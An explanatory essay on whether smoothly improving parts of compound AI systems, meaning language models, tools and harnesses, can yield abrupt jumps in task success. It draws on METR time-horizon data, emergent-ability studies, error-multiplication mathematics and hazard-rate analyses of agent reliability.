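# Whether smoothly improving AI components can produce abrupt jumps in combined capability

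## What counts as an abrupt jump in a system made of several AI components?

A composite AI system relies on several parts working together, typically a language model, the tools it calls and the checks on what it produces. Many AI products that carry out tasks are now built this way. The parts tend to improve gradually, but the whole system may not, because it can be useless while one part is slightly too weak and useful soon after that part gets slightly better. Researchers, forecasters and programmers have all called such changes jumps, but they have meant several different things by the word.

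### The parts of a composite system

Researchers usually call a system made of several AI components a "compound AI system". AIhub's *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* (2024) used the term for any system that handles AI tasks with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers (programs that fetch relevant documents) and external tools. Chen, Ye and Wang write in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) that developers build these systems because a model alone is weak at tasks that need memory, reasoning or up-to-date information.

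An AI research assistant might be asked how far rents in some city have risen since 2015, after inflation. A language model plans to find the rent figures and a consumer price index, divide the rents by the index, and check the answer. It sends two queries to a search tool, reads the tables that come back, writes a ten-line program and passes it to a code runner. A final check compares the output with the tables and sends the work back if the years or units do not match.

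A component is any part of the system whose performance can be measured separately. For example, a tester can send the search tool a thousand queries and count how often it returns the right table. The language model is also a component, but it acts as the orchestrator, deciding which tool or other model to call, what input to give it, and what to do with the answer. Component scores can therefore be misleading. A search tool that finds the right table for 95% of well-written queries will do much worse if the orchestrator writes vague ones.

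The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and retries. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM, a language model that can act, as an LLM plus a harness. In its account, the harness constructs the prompts, processes the answers, tracks the state of the work and loops through reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done. A company can therefore improve its product without changing the model, and two products built on the same model can perform quite differently.

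Two probabilities describe how well the rent assistant works. Step accuracy, written *p*, is the probability that it gets a single step right, such as making a query, reading a table or doing a calculation. Task success is the probability that it gets the whole task right. Most of the argument about jumps concerns how task success changes as *p* gradually increases.

Tasks also differ in length, which is the basis of the best-known measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and skilled professionals first attempt most of them. METR then fits an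 S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures against human task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A January note (METR, 2026) clarifies that the time horizon measures the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, not the AI's running time. AIs usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. The figure also applies to a composite system, because METR combines each model with a scaffold, its word for a harness, which it chooses using a small set of practice tasks before the real test.

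### Discontinuity, steep rise, surprise

*Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on disagreements in AI safety, distinguishes a discontinuity from a very steep rise. Its example of a discontinuity is the Heaviside step function, which jumps from one value to another without taking any value in between. A very steep rise looks the same from a distance, but it passes through every intermediate value.

The essay treats the difference as important because a steep rise implies that intermediate systems exist. Someone can build one, test it, notice that the curve is steepening and slow down. One commenter answered that the distinction loses its practical value once the change happens faster than people can react. That seems right, but a change can be continuous without taking any particular length of time. The researcher Paul Christiano expected years to pass between very powerful AI and incredibly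 powerful AI, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that those years aren't an essential part of what "continuous" means.

The remaining sense of "jump" is surprise, a rise that nobody predicted. Surprise depends on what forecasters knew, so the finished curve alone can't show it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo treat sharpness and unpredictability as separate properties in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Other writers combine the two. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses "discontinuity" for an advance that lands well above the extrapolation of past progress, and measures its size in years of progress at the old rate. By that standard, computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. This is not a discontinuity in the mathematical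 sense, because the definition compares a new result with a forecast. *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* distinguishes between the break from the earlier curve, the steepness of the slope, and the amount of clock time that passes.

Each of these can occur without the others. Suppose the maker of the rent assistant announces that the code runner will go live on Monday. Success on questions that need exact arithmetic jumps overnight, with no intermediate version of the code runner. The change is discontinuous but expected (it also falls outside the question here, because no component improved gradually). A software update that raises task success from 61% to 62% is just as discontinuous, but too small to call abrupt. Steep rises can also be predictable. Because success rates multiply along a chain of steps, an engineer who knows the number of steps can calculate in advance the range of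 *p* in which task success will rise fastest.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes a good example of a surprising improvement. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at its largest size of 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the large architectural changes they had proposed. They were therefore wrong about whether performance would rise without those changes, but the results don't show how steep the rise was. The two PaLM models on either side of it differed tenfold in training compute, and a gradual rise would fit the two points as well as a sudden one.

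Some consequential changes involve none of the three. Wei and colleagues point out that the scores of GPT-3 and PaLM rose smoothly and predictably on several question-answering and arithmetic tests, yet still beat records held by specialised models. Researchers changed which models they used after this gradual improvement passed the specialised models' scores, with no jump at that point.

### Steep along which axis?

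A rise is steep only relative to whatever runs along the bottom of the chart. The measure used from here on is the transition width: how far the input must move for task success to rise from 10% to 90%. The input may be step accuracy, training compute or calendar time, and the width has no meaning until someone says which. A discontinuity that spans the whole range has a width of zero. If task success follows a logistic curve

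success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))),

where *x* is the input, *x₀* the point of 50% success and *k* the steepness, then the width is 2 ln 9 / *k*, or about 4.4 / *k*. Doubling *k* halves the width.

The speed of progress determines how a transition's width on one axis converts to its width on another. Suppose the rent assistant goes from 10% to 90% task success while its step accuracy, *p*, rises from 96% to 99%, a width of three percentage points. If *p* improves by half a point a month, the transition takes six months, and if it improves by three points a month, it takes one. An observer who looked only at elapsed time would call the faster case abrupt and the slower one gradual, though task success depends on step accuracy in the same way in both.

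Published figures show how much turns on this choice. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite results on three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, a model with 13 billion scored 8%, and a model with 175 billion scored 80%. The last step looks like the jump. Per doubling of size it is: the score rose by about 6 points per doubling between the two small models and about 19 points per doubling after that. But per billion parameters added, the gain was 1 point between the small models and less than half a point afterwards. The same three numbers speed up on a logarithmic axis and slow down on a linear one. (With no model between 13 and 175 billion, the true curve could also hide a cliff anywhere in that gap.)

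Size is only a rough measure of how good a model is. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two larger models, LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion, stayed near it. Better training data is one of the reasons they suggest. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore plots performance against pre-training loss, the model's average error at predicting text. Performance on two exam-style tests still rose sharply at a particular loss. A better axis does sometimes flatten the curve, though. According to *Continuity Assumptions*, the jump that DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero made looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort than against calendar time.

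Progress plotted against calendar time also appears in steps, because models reach users as separate releases. METR's log of time-horizon measurements records ten additions of new models from August 2025 to May 2026, one to 55 days apart. The log omits some releases because METR does not test every model, and its dates are publication dates, which can be later than a model's release. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* observes that the gradual and lumpy pictures of AI progress both consist of discrete steps, and differ in the size and frequency of those steps.

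Whether users of a composite system see an abrupt jump depends on the size of each release relative to the transition width. If the width is three points of step accuracy, releases that each add half a point will take the rent assistant through several stages of partial usefulness. A single release that adds four points can take it from mostly failing to mostly succeeding in a day. Users then experience a discontinuity, but the developer, who may have saved versions from the middle of training, could have measured a steep but continuous rise.

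Whether a jump looks abrupt also depends on whether the vertical axis shows success on one task or an average over many. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average near 50% therefore described only a minority of the tasks. If individual tasks flip suddenly from failure to success at different times, the average across a large test suite can rise gradually, even though someone who depends on one of those tasks sees an abrupt change.

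### How the dispute began

The debate started with single models. Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. They wrote that performance stays "near-random until a certain critical threshold of scale" and then climbs well above chance. They also applied the term to techniques that help only large models, such as asking a model to write out its intermediate steps, which beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

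Krakauer and colleagues object to this use of "emergent". In the science of complex systems, they argue, emergence means a new, simpler description that still predicts the system's behaviour, as fluid dynamics does for a mass of molecules, and it requires no abrupt change. Here "emergent ability" keeps the narrower sense used by Wei and colleagues. They also raised an early version of the question about composite systems. One of their suggestions for future work is an artificial task with several sub-tasks, on which researchers could observe how each sub-task improves with scale and whether the combination "unlocks" an ability.

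More recently, on 4 January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, where models get "incrementally better" in a way that tips across "an invisible capability line" and many harder coding problems become solvable. In his account, the models improved gradually, but the range of work they could do expanded suddenly. Crossing the line is also a surprise because no one can see it in advance. His remark does not require a strict discontinuity.

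Those who expect jumps argue that they can arise because the components depend on one another. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), once a model's accuracy on each step is already high, a small further gain can greatly lengthen the tasks it completes. An orchestrator might also become just good enough to use a powerful tool properly, and the system would then gain most of the tool's value at once. It would then be hard to predict from each component's smooth progress when the whole system will become useful.

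Sceptics reply that many reported jumps come from how results are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute them mainly to all-or-nothing metrics, which count only fully correct results. The same outputs can show steady improvement under partial-credit metrics, which reward each correct part. AI Impacts bases its doubt on the history of technology in general. It looked for single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress, verified around five, and knew of several other likely cases.

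## How much does a long chain of steps sharpen small gains at each step?

When every step of a task has to go right, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of success at each step. Small gains at each step can therefore make a composite system much more useful. Whether the change is also sudden depends on how quickly errors become rarer.

### From one step to a chain

Suppose the rent assistant needs *n* steps, gets each one right with the same probability *p*, and never repairs a mistake. Suppose also that its errors are independent, so that success at one step doesn't alter the odds at the next. It then gets the first two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and all *n* steps with probability

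P = pⁿ,

where *P* is task success. Real agents don't meet these assumptions exactly, though according to *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) this formula described the fall in success on longer tasks better than a straight line or a sudden cliff in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

With ten steps, improving the accuracy of each step from 95% to 96% raises the share of tasks the assistant completes from 60% to 66%. With 100 steps, the same improvement raises it from 0.6% to 1.7%, a much larger relative gain, although the assistant still fails almost every task.

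The general rule comes from differentiating the formula, which gives

dP / P = n × dp / p.

In a task of *n* steps, a small relative gain in step accuracy *p* produces a relative gain in task success about *n* times as large. A 1% gain in *p* therefore raises task success by about 10% over ten steps. Over 100 steps this approximation is no longer accurate. It gives a doubling of task success, but the actual increase is to 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times the original rate.

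The same formula also gives the longest chain that a system can complete with a chosen probability *s*. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives a horizon of

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For 50% success this is ln(0.5) / ln(*p*), which is close to 0.69 / (1 − *p*) when *p* is near 1. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* derives the formula from the same assumptions and works out how sensitive the horizon is to step accuracy. At 80% accuracy the 50% horizon is 3.1 steps, and one more percentage point extends it to 3.3. Going from 98% to 99% extends it from 34 steps to 69.

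That last percentage point matters so much because it halves the error rate. Doubling the horizon again takes only another half point, from 99% to 99.5%, and the next doubling takes a quarter of a point. So a chart of step accuracy can appear to level off while the length of the tasks a system can complete keeps doubling.

### The transition in step accuracy

Solving pⁿ = 0.1 and pⁿ = 0.9 gives the two ends of the transition width.

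| Steps | Step accuracy at 10% task success | Step accuracy at 90% task success | Width, in percentage points | Halvings of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 80 | 3.17 |
| 10 | 79.4% | 99.0% | 19.5 | 4.29 |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2.2 | 4.43 |
| 1,000 | 99.77% | 99.99% | 0.22 | 4.45 |

For long chains, the width of the transition is close to ln(9) / *n*, so a chain ten times as long has a transition about a tenth as wide. Measured by step accuracy, long chains do sharpen small gains. On a 1,000-step task, a system goes from 10% to 90% success while its step accuracy rises by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

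In the final column, by contrast, the number of times the error rate must halve hardly changes beyond ten steps. A gain of 0.22 points here means cutting the error rate from about 1 in 435 to about 1 in 9,500. The formula gives no reason to think this is easier than cutting it from 1 in 5 to 1 in 95, which is roughly what the ten-step task requires.

### The transition in calendar time

The length of the transition depends on how the error rate falls. The calculation below combines the formula with an assumed rate of progress and does not come from a published study.

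If the error rate per step is ε = 1 − *p*, the success rate on a task of *n* steps, pⁿ, is very close to e^(−nε) when ε is small. Halving ε halves the exponent, which is the same as taking the square root of the success rate. A system that starts at 10% therefore rises to 32% after one halving, then to 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%, regardless of the number of steps.

Task success is 10% when *nε* is 2.30 and 90% when *nε* is 0.105. To go from one to the other, the error rate has to fall by a factor of about 22, or about 4.5 halvings. That takes about 31 months if the error rate halves every seven months, and about 18 months if it halves every four.

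The length of the chain determines when the transition happens. If the error rate starts at ε₀ and halves every *T* months, task success after *t* months is

P = e^(−n × ε₀ × 2^(−t/T)).

Doubling *n* delays the rise in task success by *T* months but doesn't make it more sudden, because the curve keeps its shape. If errors halve every seven months, a chain ten times as long reaches any given success rate 3.3 halvings, or 23 months, later. At its steepest, task success rises by only about 3.6 percentage points a month at that pace, and by about 6.4 if errors halve every four months.

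The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) applied similar mathematics to METR's tests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He measured task length in minutes of human work instead of steps, and assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet made a fatal error always has the same chance of making one in the next minute. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task of one length has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long.

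Ord pointed out that if the hazard rate halved every seven months, the 50% and 80% time horizons would both double every seven months, as METR had found. He also estimated that the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 90% horizon about two years after. Without his rounding, the success rate at a given length takes 19 months to rise from 50% to 90%. The rise from 10% to 50% takes 12 months, so the full rise from 10% to 90% again takes 31 months.

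Real transitions may be slower than this. A constant hazard rate implies that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that it was only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord has since concluded that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

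The conclusion about calendar time also depends on errors halving at a steady pace. If step accuracy instead rose by half a percentage point every month, the 100-step chain would pass through its transition in about four months and the ten-step chain in 39, so long chains would succeed more suddenly. But the error rate would have to fall faster and faster in relative terms, from 2% to 1% in two months and from 1% to 0.5% in one. If time horizons double at a steady rate, the formula implies that errors halve at a steady rate too.

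Success on a long chain therefore changes abruptly only if the error rate at each step falls abruptly, although multiplication across the steps makes such a fall very valuable. A single release that cut the error rate to a tenth of its old value would raise task success from 10% to 79% at once, whether the chain had 100 steps or 10,000.

### Components with different success rates

The parts of a composite system are rarely equally good. If a task needs *m* different components and their errors are independent, task success is

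P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

No system of this kind can succeed more often than its weakest component. Suppose the rent assistant writes a usable query 95% of the time, finds the right table 95% of the time, and writes correct code 98% of the time, but reads the table correctly only 30% of the time. It completes about 27% of its tasks. Perfecting the other three components would raise that to 30%, while doubling the accuracy of table reading would raise it to 53%.

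Multiplying the components' success rates produces a steep rise only if the components become good at about the same time. Suppose a task depends on four components. Each gets its part right half the time and needs a year of steady progress to become perfect. If all four improve during the same year, task success rises from 10% to 90% in about ten months. If they improve one after another, the same rise takes about 38 months.

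A single component that lags behind the others can still produce a steep rise in task success if it improves quickly. Once every other component works, task success follows the success rate of the remaining one. An observer who sees only the combined result may mistakenly attribute the jump to how the components combine.

### Combining skills inside a model

The same multiplication may apply to skills within a single model. Researchers developed this idea in 2023, during the early debate about emergent abilities. They tested whether gradual learning of separate skills could look sudden when a task needed all of them, though their work did not involve orchestrators or tools.

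In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The training images showed circles or triangles, red or blue, large or small, with some combinations left out. The researchers then asked the models to generate the missing combinations. Classifiers estimated the probability that a generated image had the right shape, the right colour and the right size, and the score was the product of these three probabilities.

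The model began to produce correct images of missing combinations around the 20th pass through the data if they differed from the nearest training example in one property. The small blue triangle differed in two, and the model began to produce it correctly around the 40th pass, with a sudden rise in its score. Progress on the same images looked smooth when the researchers added the contributions of the three properties instead of multiplying them.

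Colour was the bottleneck, because the models drew rough shapes and sizes early in training but kept using red, the more common colour, for much longer. By the time they learned to make the triangle blue, shape and size accounted for little of the remaining error. Much of the steepness probably came from the late improvement in colour, with multiplication keeping the score low until then. The experiment supports the claim that a combined capability appears only once its slowest component has improved. It is weaker evidence that several gradual improvements can add up to a jump.

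Okawa and colleagues also offered a toy model. Suppose a model has probability *q* of learning each basic ability in any one time step. The probability that it knows all *n* abilities after *t* steps is

(1 − (1 − q)^t)ⁿ.

The researchers plotted this formula and noted that it closely resembled the learning curves, but they did not fit it to their data. The formula assumes that the model learns each ability independently and never forgets one. Under these assumptions, the time needed to learn a combination grows with the logarithm of the number of abilities in it.

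Okawa and colleagues describe the curves for larger combinations as much sharper, but whether they are depends on what one compares. With *q* at 5%, the chance of knowing a single ability goes from 10% to 90% between about step 2 and step 45. The same rise runs from step 31 to step 89 for a combination of ten abilities, and from step 74 to step 134 for 100 abilities. The rise looks sudden for larger combinations because it follows a long flat stretch, but it takes slightly longer than for a single ability. As with chains of steps, adding abilities mostly delays the curve, because the chance of still lacking an ability shrinks by a constant fraction at each step.

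Later experiments cast doubt on the assumption of independence. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, often learned the parts of an arithmetic calculation in parallel or in the reverse of the natural order. They could learn some parts only after mastering others. Learning in parallel would tend to sharpen the final rise, while waiting for earlier skills would tend to spread it out.

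Both patterns may depend on the network. In the shallowest networks tested in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026), the slowest of 16 rules for combining information took 5.4 times as long to appear as the fastest, compared with only 1.2 times as long in the deepest.

*AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) tests more directly whether success rates multiply. Language models and human experts wrote 210 questions that each required two different skills from MATH, an established set of problems. If a model applies each skill correctly with probability *X*, and the two successes are independent, it should solve about *X*² of the new questions. GPT-4 Omni scored 78% on MATH and 60% on the new questions, almost exactly the square. Llama-3-70B scored 42% and 16%, against a prediction of 17%.

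One exception to the pattern was a small reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 73% on MATH and 63% on the new questions, about ten points above the prediction. The experts also often chose questions that language models had answered wrongly, which could have lowered the scores for reasons unrelated to multiplication. The researchers suggested that questions needing *k* skills might produce scores near *X* to the power *k*, but they tested only pairs of skills.

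In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) studied combinations of skills using scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's size, its training data and its loss. Part of the loss is unavoidable because people can continue a sentence in many ways. The rest, called excess loss, reflects the model's misunderstandings, and a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves it.

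Their theory also assumes that each piece of text requires a random set of skills, and that multiple-choice questions about the text capture the misunderstandings behind the excess loss. They used these assumptions to derive how competence at *k*-tuples, or groups of *k* skills, improves with scale. If the excess loss falls by a factor of *k*, the theory guarantees the same competence on *k*-tuples as it previously guaranteed on single skills.

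The main step of the proof is to join *k* pieces of text into one and count the joined text as a failure if the model gets any question in it wrong. This gives the model about *k* times as many chances to fail. Dividing the loss by *k* cancels the increase, so the original guarantee applies to the joined text.

With one halving per tenfold increase in scale, pairs of skills reach the old single-skill level after a tenfold increase, groups of four after a hundredfold increase, and groups of eight after a thousandfold increase. The same relationship holds in e^(−nε), where halving the error rate allows twice as many steps at the same success rate. Larger combinations arrive later, but nothing in the theory implies that they arrive more abruptly. Arora and Goyal preferred the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually as models and datasets grow.

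The theory also helps explain how a model could handle combinations it has never seen. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 10³² possible groups of eight, far more than any training set could contain. But the guarantees hold only on average, over text similar to the training data, so they do not show which combinations a model will learn. Arora and Goyal also note that real progress could be faster than their lower bounds.

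In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learn composite tasks after their components. They made the composite tasks by chaining simple ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals. They recorded when each task first passed a fixed accuracy threshold during training. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task passed no earlier than its components. In 19 it passed before one of them, and in three before both.

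Those exceptions are hard to explain with a simple product of success rates, which cannot exceed the success rate of the weakest step. In all three cases where the composite came before both components, the task involved giving the first letter of a word. The models may have performed that operation more reliably inside the longer task than when tested on it alone, in which case the separate test gave too low a value for *p*.

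## Do the errors of real agents multiply in this way?

The formula pⁿ assumes that an error is equally likely at every step, that one error doesn't change the odds of another, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents break all three assumptions. Some of these differences make task success rise more steeply as agents improve, and others make it rise more gradually.

### A long task with the plan supplied

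An agent can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked a fact, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* isolates the third kind of failure. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. They told all the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

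All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. By turn 15, though, even the best of them, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have reached that point without a mistake in 86% of runs. The researchers also measured accuracy on single turns, counting a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong. This accuracy fell as the runs went on. The larger models lasted much longer than the smaller ones, although most models had similar accuracy on the first turn.

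The growing length of the transcript and the model's own mistakes in it were both likely causes of the decline in accuracy. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled what share were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Over 100 turns, length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but past errors still made them less accurate.

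Self-conditioning violates the assumption of independence, but it can't explain why so few runs stayed free of errors, because a model's history contains no mistakes to imitate until it makes its first one. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks that can still succeed after a few errors, because an agent whose first mistake leads to ten more gains little from being allowed a few.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. This may be because of their training, or because their earlier reasoning was removed from the transcript. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, so changing the harness can reduce the problem without changing the model.

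Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. The test measured the largest number of words whose values a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond about six. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while its reasoning version, R1, could add over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If their errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,900.

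The difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 is abrupt, but it came from a new way of training and using the model, so it isn't an example of small gains adding up. The task is also artificial. A model could in principle do the additions in parallel, and a real agent has to choose among many possible actions. The scoring gave the model no credit for correcting its earlier mistakes.

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives some evidence on whether agents correct their errors. It classifies 31 failed runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 of OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in two. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, but the newer model seems to have been better at trying something else when an action failed.

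Task success can rise faster if agents also get better at repairing their errors, because only unrepaired errors make a task fail. Suppose that errors per step halve every seven months, and that the share an agent fails to repair halves too. Together, these gradual improvements cut unrepaired errors by three quarters every seven months, so task success rises from 10% to 90% in about 16 months instead of 31. METR's time horizons already include this effect because they measure success on whole tasks, so adding the gain to the trend would count it twice.

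### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

If the hazard rate were constant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across all the models METR tested, however, the 80% horizon was only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizon rather than about a third, so success depends less steeply on task length than a constant rate implies.

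A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this pattern even if the hazard rate is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing half of all one-hour tasks and a 10% chance of completing the other half, so that its average is 50%. If every task becomes twice as long, its chances fall to 81% and 1%, for an average of 41%. A single constant hazard rate would give 25%. If every task becomes half as long, the average is 63%, compared with 71% under a single rate. Relative to a single rate, the easy tasks raise the average at long durations and the hard ones lower it at short durations. In this example the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, which is a fifth of the 50% horizon and within METR's range.

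METR's tasks do vary in this way. METR's researchers noted that tasks that take people the same time differ widely in difficulty for models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of sets of repeated runs, each set by one model on one task. In 83% of the sets, every run ended the same way, while about 60% would be expected under independence.

The mixture also slows the rise in average success over time. If the hazard rate on both kinds of task halves every seven months, success on each kind goes from 10% to 90% in 31 months, as before, but average success takes 52 months. The result is similar for METR's fitted curves, where the 80% horizon is between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon. If both horizons double every seven months, average success at a fixed task length would take between 44 and 57 months to rise from 10% to 90%.

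### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

A flatter curve could also mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. An agent might be most likely to fail early, for example, while it is choosing an approach. Hamilton (2026) compared the problem to one in biology. Large mammals have many more cells that could become cancerous, yet they live for a long time, probably because they evolved better ways to correct errors. Larger models working on longer tasks might need a similar reduction in their hazard rate.

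Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to the data,

P = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where *t* is the length of the task, *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. A value of 1 gives a constant hazard rate, a lower value a falling one and a higher value a rising one. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Hamilton's estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that agents' hazard rates probably fall.

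Ord had already found the human results odd in 2025. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded only 0.4% of the time at 12 hours (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it). He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the pattern might arise because the graph combined people of different abilities. In a footnote, he warned that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern for AI agents.

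*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, dated November 2026, supported that warning with a proof that curves like those fitted to METR's data can arise from tasks whose hazard rates are constant, falling or even rising, provided that the tasks differ enough in difficulty. A fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within each task is at least 0.6. In one simulation every task had a constant hazard rate, yet a Weibull fit to the combined results gave a shape of 0.53. Hamilton's fits therefore describe how success varies across tasks of different lengths, but can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

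Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is, the chance that two separate attempts at a 30-minute task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at an equally difficult 60-minute task succeeds. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for their average. If the hazard rate falls during a task, the long attempt should do better, because its second half is safer than a fresh start, and if the rate rises, it should do worse.

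This test gave no clear sign of a falling hazard rate for any model in two public releases of METR's data, which had 170 and 228 tasks. In the older release, comparisons between runs from different batches pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models. Results from the newer release were less consistent. Such comparisons were possible for five leading models and pointed to a rising rate for three of them. A separate analysis that used only tasks with measured human times found no clear rise for any of the ten leading models.

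These results depend on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. METR also never observed the same task at two lengths, so an apparent rise in the hazard rate could mean either that errors build up during a task or that tasks taking people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an agent. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by lengthening the same task in stages and running each version repeatedly.

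### Failures that come faster than multiplication predicts

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim in *Beyond pass@1* that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of the shortest tasks. If the next group required twice as many steps and errors were independent, the model should have completed 28.6% of those tasks, but it completed only 12.1%.

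That example isn't typical of the whole study. The table shows averages across all ten models, again assuming that the number of steps doubles from each group to the next. The predictions are calculated from the published success rates.

| Human time | Predicted task success | Observed task success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | (starting point) | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 62% | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 46% | 50.5% |
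| 2 hours or more | 29% | 52.1% |

Success fell slightly faster than predicted at first and much more slowly after that. On the longest tasks, all ten models did better than predicted. The time a task takes people was also a poor guide to the number of steps. Document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. The average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

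For a given average error rate, clustered errors leave more runs with no errors, so clustering can't explain the faster decline that Khanal and colleagues attribute to it. They suggest that errors cluster because an agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to persist in it. With ten steps and a 5% chance of error at each, independent errors leave 60% of runs clean. If all the errors fell in the same runs, 95% would be clean. Success declines faster than independent errors predict only if the error rate itself rises on longer tasks.

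Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. They collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. How long a task could get before agents failed depended on the domain. They describe robot-control agents that reliably make a single movement but fail completely when they need three in a row, while web agents cope with a similar number of steps. As tasks grew longer, failures of planning and memory became dominant. An agent can hardly forget an instruction in a two-step task, so a short test may miss the errors that matter most in a long one. A language model classified the failures, and the researchers checked its labels against experts' labels on only 40 runs.

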